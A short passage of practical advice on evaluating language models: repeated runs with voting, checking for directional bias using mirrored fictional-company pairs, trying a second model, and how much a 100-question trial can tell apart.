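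The builder should then run the same copy several times on each question. Voting can reduce mistakes that appear in only some runs, but not those that recur. Recurring mistakes may all be in the same direction, which the builder can test with mirrored cases like the pairs of fictional companies suggested earlier. If they are, a simple correction may be enough.

A second model is worth testing after that, both on questions the first model keeps getting wrong and on questions it gets right. Its score on a public benchmark doesn't show whether it would correct the first model's mistakes. A trial of a hundred questions will usually reveal a 20-point difference between designs but not a 5-point one, so it can identify the main failure but can't rank two similar remedies.
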